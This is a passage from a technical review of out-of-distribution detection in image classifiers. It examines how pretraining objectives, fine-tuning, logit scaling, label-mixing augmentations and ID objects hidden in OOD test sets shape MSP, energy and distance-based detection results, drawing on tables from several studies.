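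Ben Ammar and colleagues, with a partly different group of OOD datasets, had found 88.26% with MSP and 93.45% with energy for a ViT-B/16 that did learn from ImageNet-21k labels. BEiT's results are slightly higher with MSP (89.00%) and lower with energy (89.85%). Most of MOODv2's lead in plain confidence scores may disappear against stronger supervised models.

BEiT v2's tokens don't come from images alone. According to MMClassification's *BEiT V2* page, its tokeniser is trained by distillation to make the tokens carry more meaning. The timm card names the teacher as CLIP, so information from captions reaches the masked model through the tokens it predicts. This doesn't seem to explain the results in MOODv2, since the original BEiT, whose tokeniser was trained by reconstruction, did about equally well. But BEiT v2 can't serve as a second, independent test of learning from images alone.

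### Tests with masked autoencoders

MAE would better test the claim about reconstruction, because it predicts pixels and has no tokeniser that might bring in outside knowledge. Most available tests freeze its encoder and use distance scores. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared frozen MAE, DINO and DINOv2 encoders, scoring images by their distance to the nearest training images. It singled out DINOv2 as competitive with the best existing methods, and suggested that this is because DINOv2 combines masked prediction with an objective that tells images apart.

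The clearest numbers come from a related task, finding defects in photographs of industrial products. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compared encoders inside an otherwise fixed detector. Detection reached 97.25% with MAE, 97.65% with a supervised transformer and 99.20% with DINO. The paper attributes MAE's low score to its pixel-level objective, which teaches it little about meaning, and found that encoders combining contrastive and masked training did best. A scratch on a known product isn't an unfamiliar class, so this is limited evidence about OOD detection. Still, attention to small visual details ought to help in finding defects, and MAE had no advantage.

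Fine-tuning may change this ranking. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* reports that MAE and BEiT do poorly without fine-tuning but match DINO in classification after full fine-tuning. This agrees with MOOD's ablation, where fine-tuning on ID labels alone raised the masked model from 51.1% to 92.9% on ImageNet-30.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated MOOD's comparison with the labelled stage given to every model or to none. Doing so would take fairly little compute, at least for BEiT and MoCo v3, because their base-size models without ImageNet-21k labels are public. These two models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-1K (83.10% and 83.00%), so comparing MSP and energy on them would remove the largest known difference between the models in MOODv2.

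## The effects of fine-tuning, pretraining data and faulty test sets

The models compared in MOODv2 differed in the labels they had learned from as well as in their training objectives. Such differences are common because most comparisons use public models, whose makers chose their own data and fine-tuning recipes. The way the head is added, the pretraining data and mistakes in the OOD test sets can each change detection results as much as the objective seems to.

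### How a linear probe sets the scale of the logits

A linear probe trains only the head's weights W and offsets b. If some head classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its W and b always lowers the cross-entropy loss, as it does for a full network, so no finite values minimize the loss. The size of the final logits then depends on when training stops and how strong the weight decay is. On harder data, where no head classifies every image correctly, finite values of W and b minimize the loss, but weight decay and early stopping usually make the logits smaller than those values would.

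*SABRE* (2026), a system for choosing among OOD detectors, trains a probe for up to 50 epochs and uses the version with the best validation result to compute MSP and energy. A probe that reaches its best result after 10 epochs will usually have smaller weights than one that reaches it after 50, so the same recipe can produce different logit scales for two encoders.

The scale limits how far apart two energies can be. A proof in *Beyond the Class Subspace* implies that

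|E(x) − E(y)| ≤ ‖W‖ ‖z(x) − z(y)‖ (if b is the same for both images, as it always is)

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the head can stretch a vector. Weight decay keeps ‖W‖ small and so limits the energy gap between ID and OOD images. A narrower gap wouldn't affect AUROC if the images stayed in the same order, but rescaling the logits can change the order too.

For MSP, let dⱼ be the gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and let s be the factor that multiplies all the logits. Then

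1/MSP = 1 + Σⱼ exp(−s dⱼ)

With two classes there is only one gap, so the image with the larger gap has the higher MSP at any scale. With three classes this is no longer true:

| Logits | Gaps | MSP | MSP with logits doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 5, 0) | 1 and 6 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

When s is small, exp(−s dⱼ) is close to 1 − s dⱼ, so MSP ranks images by the sum of their gaps (7 against 3 here). When s is large, MSP ranks them by their smallest gap, which is the top class's lead over the runner-up (1 against 1.5). Similarly, energy ranks images mostly by their average logit when s is small and by their largest logit when s is large. This is why doubling the head reversed the order of (4.2, 4, 4) and (5, 0, 0) in the earlier example.

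MSP and energy also treat the logits below the largest one in opposite ways, and neither works best on every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared MSP, energy and the largest logit alone on three networks. MSP had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3, and the largest logit on a Swin Transformer.

A comparison of frozen encoders at a single weight decay and training length may therefore partly reflect how well those settings suit each encoder. Repeating the comparison at several logit scales would show whether the encoders' ranking depends on them.

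### Freezing or fine-tuning the encoder

Full fine-tuning changes the features along with the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied how this affects accuracy. They use "out-of-distribution" to mean unusual images of known classes, such as sketches, so their results don't directly measure how well a model detects unknown classes.

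A network with a linear encoder B and a linear head v outputs v·Bx. Each row of the gradient of the loss with respect to B is a linear combination of the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes how B responds to directions that occur in the training data, but not how it responds to directions perpendicular to all of them.

For example, if every training input has x₂ = 0, the pretrained feature is z = x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, a linear probe learns to multiply z by 2, which is correct everywhere. Fine-tuning in very small steps, with the head starting at zero, ends with a head of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂, which gives an output of about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This is correct on every training input but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

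Experiments on real networks matched the theory. Kumar and colleagues started from MoCo v2 and CLIP encoders and tested ten kinds of distribution shift. Compared with a linear probe, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on ordinary test images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on shifted images from 66% to 59%. Fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were weaker (MoCo v1) or the shift was very small. Training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning from that head, changed the features 10 to 100 times less than fine-tuning alone and gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of images.

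The same distortion could help or harm OOD detection. In the example, an input along x₂ gets a weaker output after fine-tuning (1.25 instead of 2). The weaker output is an error if the input belongs to a known class, but if the input is unfamiliar, it would help a detector that treats large logits as a sign of familiarity. In a real network, an unfamiliar image's features could instead line up by chance with a class vector in the new head, producing a large logit that makes the image look familiar.

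A direct test of fine-tuning would measure MSP and energy on one encoder, first with a linear probe and then after full fine-tuning. Such a comparison is hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest results use distance scores, and they differ on whether fine-tuning is necessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) found that frozen features were enough for accurate detection, and that detection improved with the quality of the features. In MOOD's ablation, by contrast, the masked model performed close to chance on ImageNet-30 until it was trained with labels.

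*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* falls in between. It tested vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, using the Mahalanobis distance. Before fine-tuning, some of the encoders had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO. Fine-tuning improved every one of them, and the best then scored below 30%. The benefit of adapting to the ID classes outweighed any distortion that fine-tuning caused.

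The learning rate used for fine-tuning also mattered, and it affected different scores in opposite ways. When the score was the largest logit, FPR95 on NINCO ranged from about 45% to 60%, and the better models had usually been fine-tuned at a rate of 0.03 rather than 0.01. With the Mahalanobis distance, the higher rate made detection much worse. On the synthetic images that come with NINCO, most encoders had an FPR95 near zero after fine-tuning at 0.01, but none got below 30% at 0.03. Classification accuracy showed little sign of this problem. Anyone comparing objectives with one public checkpoint for each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of pretraining.

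### Supervised pretraining and MSP

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, measured how much supervised pretraining alone changes MSP. They trained some WideResNets from scratch and pretrained others on a labeled, small-image version of ImageNet-1K before fine-tuning them. The table gives AUROC from scratch and with pretraining, averaged over five runs. For the two CIFAR columns, the near-OOD set is the other CIFAR dataset. For Tiny ImageNet, it consists of ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1K.

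| OOD images | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID | Tiny ImageNet as ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | 49.4 → 67.4 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| SVHN | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
| Places365 | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | 76.8 → 74.6 |
| Near-OOD set | 87.1 → 90.7 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 71.7 |
| Mean of eight sets | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | 71.8 → 73.9 |

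Two kinds of random noise account for 86% of the 14-point average gain from pretraining on CIFAR-100. The average gain on the other six OOD datasets was 2.6 points, and there was no gain when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the average gain would have been a slight loss without the Gaussian noise. CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution dataset for which pretraining improved detection of every OOD dataset, including the near-OOD one.

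The pretrained CIFAR networks also differed from the others in training, as well as in starting weights. They were fine-tuned for 10 epochs at a low learning rate without dropout, while the others trained for 100 epochs with dropout. Shorter training on the ID labels probably gave the pretrained networks smaller logits, which can change MSP's ranking of images as well as its values.

### When the encoder has already seen the OOD classes

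Pretraining creates another difficulty, because the encoder's pretraining data may include classes that are outside the classifier's label set. ImageNet-21k contains many of the classes that later serve as OOD. A model pretrained on its labels has already been trained to separate those classes from the ID classes. A masked or contrastive model pretrained on the same collection uses the images without the labels, and CLIP's training data probably includes many of the same objects with captions that name them.

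This advantage may not extend to objects that were missing from the pretraining data, and it isn't an effect of the training objective. MOOD's near-OOD results on CIFAR may partly reflect this advantage, because ImageNet-21k has classes that correspond to many of those in both CIFAR datasets. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models only on ImageNet-1K.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed some of the overlap between the pretraining data and the ID classes. For Tiny ImageNet, they left its 200 classes out of the pretraining data, and the gain from pretraining was small. This may be because the removed classes had been useful, or because Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset. They also removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 when testing other abilities, such as coping with wrong training labels, and most of the benefit of pretraining remained. They didn't report OOD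 detection with those classes removed.

Their main results suggest that overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD classes isn't enough to improve detection. ImageNet-1K has at least those 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, but pretraining on it didn't help a CIFAR-100 classifier reject CIFAR-10 images. Pretraining twice, once with the OOD classes and once without them, would measure the effect of overlap properly, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

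Large collections of unlabelled images are harder to check for OOD classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports FPR95, where lower is better, for supervised and self-distilled models on an OOD set called IN-OOD. With MSP, replacing supervised training with DINO raised FPR95 from 77.4% to 80.4% for a ResNet-50 and lowered it from 79.7% to 76.1% for a small vision transformer. The largest DINOv2 model scored 56.2% with MSP and 46.9% with energy. This is a far bigger change than DINO made, but DINOv2 also has a much larger network and was trained on 142 million images, some of which may show the OOD classes.

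### ID objects in OOD test sets

An OOD test assumes that none of its images show an ID class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked this for ImageNet-1K by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common test sets. It counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

| OOD test set | Images showing an ID class |
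| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images, sampling error is at most about five points either way, so it can't explain the high rates. Some errors come from the choice of classes. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. Others are accidental, such as a plate beside a table knife, or a "striped" texture image that shows a zebra.

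Test images wrongly labelled as out-of-distribution (OOD) penalise models that recognise more objects. One "OOD" image in Places shows a desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1K class. A vision transformer gave "pole" a probability of 53%, above its acceptance threshold of 38%, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 with the same threshold missed the pole. Its top prediction was "horse cart", at 9%, so it rejected the image, and the benchmark counted this as a correct detection.

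ID objects in an OOD test set can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 41.6% of the test images show ID objects, as in SSB-hard. A strong model accepts 90% of those images and 30% of the truly OOD ones, while a weak model accepts 60% and 40%. The strong model wrongly accepts fewer OOD images, but its measured FPR95 is 55%, which is worse than the weak model's 48%.

Contamination also limits the best score a detector can get. If the contaminated images get the same scores as ordinary ID images, a detector that separates all the other images perfectly will still have an FPR95 of about 40% and an AUROC of 79% on SSB-hard. SSB-hard is one of the two standard near-OOD sets for ImageNet, so part of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection comes from faulty images.

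Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their samples and tested a vision transformer again. On Places, its FPR95 fell by 19.6% with MSP and by 26.3% with the Mahalanobis distance, so the faulty images had also made the difference between the two scores look smaller. The ranking of models also changed. With MSP, CLIP-pretrained transformers had been best on the older test sets, but a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, did better on the cleaned NINCO set.

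When MOODv2 scored images with MSP, BEiT's lead over the supervised transformer was largest on Textures and ImageNet-O. Contamination doesn't easily explain those larger leads, since it tends to lower the score of the model that recognises more objects. Still, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O give better evidence because they are much cleaner, and BEiT's average lead on those two is 6.4 points, about half its overall average.

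### NINCO results by type of pretraining

To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image and discarded any that showed even part of an ID object. They saw a transformer's five most likely classes beside each image as a reminder of what to look for. This may have made the test slightly easier for similar transformers, because the inspectors were more likely to notice ID objects that those models recognise.

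They then tested 26 public models. The table shows the six versions of one architecture, a ViT-B that takes 384 × 384 pixel images, all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. LAION-2B and OpenAI refer to two separate CLIP models, and ImageNet-12k is a large part of ImageNet-21k. The relative cosine score applies a softmax to the cosine similarities between an image's features and the class means. The last four columns give FPR95 averaged over NINCO's 64 classes, so lower is better.

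| Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.1 | 69.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-21k labels | 86.0 | 51.9 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 86.6 | 61.9 | 65.8 | 52.7 | 49.1 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 86.2 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B), then ImageNet-12k labels | 87.2 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 40.2 |
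| CLIP (OpenAI), then ImageNet-12k labels | 87.0 | 48.8 | 44.1 | 57.7 | 39.1 |

With MSP, the apparent disadvantage of contrastive pretraining comes mostly from missing labels. CLIP models without a labelled training stage do 10 to 13 points worse with MSP than models pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, even though the CLIP models classify slightly more accurately. Adding a labelled stage to the same CLIP encoders removes this gap completely and lowers FPR95 by 12 and 16 points with MSP and by 16 and 26 points with energy.

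The labelled stage hardly changed CLIP's Mahalanobis results, and made one of them worse. This matters for MOODv2's comparison of BEiT with MoCo v3, because BEiT almost certainly had a labelled stage and MoCo v3 probably didn't. BEiT's lead was twice as large with energy as with MSP, which is consistent with the effect of extra labels. But BEiT also led by 13 points with the Mahalanobis distance, and the CLIP results suggest that a labelled stage wouldn't necessarily produce that lead.

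Pretraining also affected which confidence score was better. Energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on eight of the nine models pretrained only on ImageNet-21k, but a higher FPR95 on 11 of the 12 models without pretraining. The pattern was less clear in AUROC. On a DeiT3 (a vision transformer trained with a different supervised recipe) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP (56.3% against 61.8%) but a worse AUROC (74.9% against 81.1%).

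Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked which NINCO classes appear in ImageNet-21k, and saw no substantial difference in how pretraining affected the two groups. For the best distance scores this seems right. For MSP and energy, their own figures suggest otherwise. Seven architectures appear both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, and these are the average reductions in FPR95, in points:

| Score | OOD classes in ImageNet-21k | OOD classes not in ImageNet-21k |
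| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Energy | 31.4 | 15.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |

With MSP and energy, pretraining helped about twice as much on classes the model had already seen, and the gain was larger for them in all seven pairs. But only about nine of the 64 classes are missing from ImageNet-21k, so a few unusual classes among those nine could produce much of the difference. Pretraining also helped on those nine, so prior exposure can't fully explain the gains.

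A detector can fail to reject images of a class that its model learned in pretraining. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. After the transformer was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, which has sea lions but no fur seals, the best detector in the study accepted 98% of the photographs as ID. Fine-tuning may have removed the distinction between fur seals and sea lions from the features, or the distance score may have given it too little weight.

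More recent results suggest that a labelled stage helps less consistently. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) averaged FPR95 over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures. Adding ImageNet-12k labels to CLIP lowered the average from 55.2% to 49.0% with MSP, and from 65.3% to 51.9% with the largest logit. But for DeiT3, ImageNet-21k pretraining raised it slightly with MSP, from 55.0% to 56.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found an improvement on NINCO alone. Contamination in SSB-hard and Textures may explain some of this disagreement.

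Janiak and colleagues also included a BEiT v2 listed as trained only on ImageNet-1K, which can be compared with supervised models that also lacked the larger set of labels. With MSP, its FPR95 was 52.2%, compared with 56.5% for a supervised ViT and 55.0% for DeiT3. With the largest logit, FPR95 was 50.7% for BEiT v2, 50.4% for the ViT and 59.2% for DeiT3. The masked model had a small advantage with MSP, but did no better than the supervised ViT with the largest logit.

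## Comparisons that hold architecture and training data fixed

Krumpl and colleagues avoided the usual differences in architecture and pretraining data between public models by testing only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. They scored each of 56 such networks with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD test sets, grouped as near, far, extreme and synthetic. None of the networks had been optimised for OOD detection.

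Seven of the 56 networks use contrastive learning, self-distillation or SwAV's related clustering task. Another 22 use altered training images, 15 use adversarial training (training on images changed to fool the network), and ten use modern training recipes built for high accuracy. The remaining two are the original ResNet-50 and a network with frozen random filters. None of the 56 uses masked image modelling, which appears only in a small extra test on vision transformers.

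### Contrastive and self-distilled encoders

Each of the seven encoders has a classification head trained on ImageNet labels. The table, from the supplement by Krumpl and colleagues, gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent, averaged over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy (original ResNet-50) | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
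| SimCLRv2 | 74.96 | 87.99 | 41.76 |
| DINO | 75.32 | 87.46 | 40.19 |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.62 | 85.58 | 49.76 |
| MoCo v3, 300 epochs | 72.84 | 85.34 | 50.55 |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.99 | 84.11 | 50.33 |
| SwAV | 75.33 | 84.07 | 53.38 |
| SupCon | 77.37 | 79.02 | 63.43 |

Cross-entropy has the highest AUROC in the table, but SimCLRv2 and DINO have slightly better FPR95s, and DINO's is the lowest of all 56 networks. Whether these two objectives help or harm detection therefore depends on the measure.

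Each row describes a single network, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. The adversarially trained networks give a rough idea of how much. One was trained with alterations of size zero, which amounts to ordinary training, and reached 88.90%. Three others, trained with very small alterations, reached between 88.37% and 88.86%. Gaps of less than a point therefore mean little, and SimCLRv2 is only 1.1 points behind the original network. MoCo v3 and SwAV are 3.5 and 5 points behind, which is harder to attribute to chance.

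Training length matters too. MoCo v3's AUROC rose 1.5 points between 100 and 1,000 epochs, almost as much as the gap between its longest run and DINO. Networks with similar objectives can also differ a lot in how well they detect out-of-distribution images. DINO and SwAV both train without negatives and have nearly the same accuracy, but their FPR95s are 13 points apart.

SupCon did worst, although it uses labels and has the highest accuracy in the table. Its results vary less across detectors and OOD sets than those of any other network in the study, so a few failing detectors can't account for the low average. Tack and colleagues had found that SupCon clearly improved MSP on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet-30. Krumpl and colleagues don't test why SupCon does badly, and with only one public network, they can't separate the effect of its loss from that of the rest of its training recipe.

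### What an average over 21 detectors hides

Seven of the 21 detectors, including MSP, energy and the largest logit, use only the logits or softmax probabilities. The others use features, activations in earlier layers, or gradients. Krumpl and colleagues show each network's MSP and energy results only in scatter plots, so they give no exact figure for MSP on DINO or energy on SimCLRv2. The averages could hide a gain in one score and a loss in another.

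They may also favour the original ResNet-50, because researchers developed many of these detectors on networks trained that way. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large activations before computing a score such as energy. It does best or nearly best on the original network, as do several other detectors that reshape activations. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations in many layers, loses only 1.7 points on average when applied to the other networks.

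Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much detection performance depends on such pairings. The analysis splits the variation in AUROC into parts due to the network, the detector, the OOD category and their combinations.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
| --- | --- |
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Network and detector together | 21.05 |
| Network alone | 9.69 |
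| All three together | 8.66 |
| Detector alone | 7.08 |
| Detector and OOD category together | 5.30 |
| Network and OOD category together | 3.39 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 |

The second row measures how much a detector's success depends on the network it scores. Suppose detector A reaches 90% on one network and 80% on another, while detector B reaches 80% and 90%. Each network and each detector averages 85%, but both detectors do ten points better on one network than on the other. All of the variation in this example would count as an interaction between network and detector.

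Interactions also pick up more random variation than single factors do, because they have many more combinations to fit. Dividing an interaction's share by its F-value, reported in the supplement, gives the share that unexplained variation alone would produce, which can then be subtracted. For network and detector together, this is 21.05/8.47, or 2.5 points, which leaves a real effect of about 18.6%. For all three factors together, it is 8.66/1.16, or 7.5 points, which leaves very little. The interaction between network and detector is therefore large, but the three-way interaction, which Krumpl and colleagues call non-trivial, is mostly what one would expect without any real effect.

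Leaving out the near-OOD sets raised the share due to the interaction between network and detector to 33.9% and cut the share due to the OOD category to 6.8%. Most detectors do poorly on near-OOD images whatever the network, so including these images hides some of how much performance depends on which detector is paired with which network.

The 9.69% for the network alone depends on which networks are in the collection, which includes extreme cases such as an adversarially trained network with a mean AUROC of 70.62%. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of replacing labels with contrastive learning.

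Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best pairing is partly predictable. They measured neural collapse in classifiers trained with three variants of supervised learning, and networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors (correlations of 0.37 to 0.70). They fitted a predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to choose a shortlist of detectors for ResNet-18s, without any OOD images for those networks. On average, the best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest single detector did. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a user with no OOD images wouldn't know which detector on the shortlist was best.

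*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023), an earlier comparison of supervised and self-supervised pretraining, does report MSP by itself. When the OOD classes were absent from the pretraining data, MoCo v2 and supervised pretraining gave almost the same detection performance and the same ID accuracy. When the pretraining data contained the OOD classes, MoCo v2 did more than 20 points worse than supervised pretraining, and DINO was also much worse.

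The paper's explanation is that supervised pretraining pulls the images of each class together, while self-supervised pretraining doesn't necessarily do so. Krumpl and colleagues trained their networks only on the ID classes, so the near-tie on unseen classes is more relevant to those networks. The near-tie suggests that MSP may differ less between MoCo and cross-entropy than the average over 21 detectors does.

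### Accuracy and detection

Researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier is also better at rejecting unfamiliar images. Several earlier studies supported this, but they varied the architecture or the dataset along with the accuracy, and some tested only MSP and a few similar scores.

Krumpl and colleagues held the architecture and dataset fixed and found that detection, measured by AUROC, rises with accuracy up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 and then falls slightly. The rank correlation between the two is 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 overall. The rise comes from the adversarially trained models. As the permitted alterations to their training images grow, accuracy falls from 75.9% to as low as 54.6%, and AUROC falls from 88.9% to 70.6%. Within each of the other large groups of models, including the contrastive one, accuracy and AUROC have no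 significant correlation.

Six networks with almost the same accuracy show how little it predicts:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| A3, a recipe from the timm library | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| SupCon | 77.37 | 79.02 |

Networks trained with AugMix and AutoAugment are slightly better than the original network at both classification and detection, so higher accuracy doesn't itself cause the fall. The most accurate network, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, has an accuracy of 80.92% but a mean AUROC of 74.33%, the second lowest in the study. Janiak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Mahalanobis scores on a wider range of architectures, where an accuracy advantage of more than ten points often didn't improve detection.

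Calibration doesn't predict out-of-distribution detection well either. The rank correlation between AUROC and calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is −0.17, and Krumpl and colleagues attribute it almost entirely to the adversarially trained networks.

### Why MSP rejects misclassified images

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is more closely tied to accuracy than most scores. When an image resembles two kinds of dog, the classifier splits the probability between them and MSP falls, whether the image shows one of those dogs or an unfamiliar animal. A low MSP therefore indicates uncertainty between classes, but not whether the correct class is among them.

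Krumpl and colleagues measured this by comparing OOD images separately with correctly classified ID images and with misclassified ones. The table gives AUROC in percent. KNN scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images. In the last column, the misclassified ID images are the ones to reject, so 50% means that a score separates them from correctly classified images no better than chance.

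| Score | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

On correctly classified images, MSP is the best of the three. It loses because of the images that the classifier gets wrong. If the accuracy is a, a random ID image is correctly classified with probability a, so

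AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_misclassified

At 76% accuracy, this gives about 85.2% for MSP, 87.9% for KNN and 89.7% for GRAM. If the two AUROCs on the right stay the same, raising accuracy by ten points adds 2.3 points to MSP, 0.5 to KNN and nothing to GRAM.

This helps explain why earlier studies that relied on MSP found that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting out-of-distribution images. It can't be the whole explanation, because average AUROC also rises and then falls with accuracy when out-of-distribution images are compared only with correctly classified ones. The effect also matters when comparing objectives. The 100-epoch MoCo v3 is seven points less accurate than the original ResNet-50, and that difference alone would lower its AUROC with MSP by about 1.7 points.

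Whether this is a fault depends on the use. An engineer who wants to avoid wrong labels may be glad to reject images the classifier would get wrong, but someone searching for new species among photographs of known ones would have to sort through many false alarms.

### MixUp, CutMix and the head

Some of the largest drops in detection performance come from training methods that soften the labels. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, so an image might be labeled 70% dog and 30% truck. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label in proportion to the areas. Both methods made the original ResNet-50 more accurate but lowered its mean AUROC, from 89.07% to 84.13% with MixUp and to 79.65% with CutMix.

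Krumpl and colleagues tested the largest logit, which the energy score closely follows, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. FPR95 was 30.62% for the original network, 57.70% with MixUp, 70.93% with CutMix and 77.52% with TorchVision 2, which combines both methods with label smoothing and other changes. ReAct's FPR95 rose even more, from 16.75% for the original network to 88.55% with TorchVision 2.

The original network's feature vectors were also on average 2.9 times as long as those of TorchVision 2, and those of the MixUp and CutMix networks fell in between. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as progressive compression. That description fits the length and variance of the features, but not their effective number of dimensions, which was about twice as high for TorchVision 2 as for the original network.

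*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) shows that smaller logits harm detection when ID logits shrink by a larger fraction than OOD logits. Shrinking every image's largest logit by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged. If the largest logit is 20 for an ID image and 15 for an OOD image, reducing both by 30% gives 14 and 10.5, which keeps them in the right order. Reducing the first by 40% and the second by 10% gives 12 and 13.5, which wrongly ranks the OOD image as more familiar than the ID image.

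The gradient of cross-entropy, pₖ − tₖ, explains why the logits shrink. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the mixed label gives it 0.7, the gradient is +0.2, so training lowers the dog logit instead of raising it. Xiong and colleagues measured that ID logits shrink more than OOD logits, but the gradient alone doesn't explain this difference.

One comparison used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet-200, with one change to the training added at a time. MixUp raised accuracy from 86.37% to 86.87% but lowered AUROC from 87.00% to 84.00% with the largest logit as the confidence score. Label smoothing also clearly lowered AUROC. Erasing random parts of the images, changing their colours and shapes, and training for longer each had little effect. With a nearest-neighbour distance as the score instead, no single change moved AUROC by more than about a point.

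The contrast between the two scores suggested that much of the damage was in the final layer. Xiong and colleagues tested this on the TorchVision 2 ResNet-50 by freezing the encoder and retraining the final layer without MixUp or label smoothing. The results are averages over near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | AUROC, largest logit | FPR95, largest logit | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
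| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 76.18 | 83.02 | 53.02 | 80.64 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 72.84 | 84.75 | 79.91 |
| TorchVision 2, head retrained | 80.31 | 83.08 | 63.11 | 79.91 |

Retraining one layer, the head, recovered the entire ten-point loss in AUROC but only about two thirds of the loss in FPR95, so some damage to the features evidently remained. In the same test with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, retraining the head recovered only about two thirds of the AUROC loss.

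Two heads on the same encoder differed by ten points of AUROC. This matters when comparing training objectives because the difference is larger than the gap between cross-entropy and most of the contrastive encoders that Krumpl and colleagues tested. Those encoders came from public checkpoints, so their heads may not have been trained in the same way. Retraining all the heads with one recipe would take little compute, since Xiong and colleagues got most of the benefit with only 10% to 30% of the training images.

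Training on mixed images doesn't have to harm detection. Xiong and colleagues kept the ordinary images in training and added a loss term that makes the logits of ordinary images higher than those of mixed images. AUROC on ImageNet-200 rose to 87.72%, slightly above that of the network trained without MixUp.

### Vision transformers and a masked autoencoder

Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet-1K: a masked autoencoder (MAE), AugReg, DeiT and a model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimisation method. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but, on average, no better at detecting OOD images. With the transformers, performance fell most for detectors that reshape activations and fairly little for distance scores.

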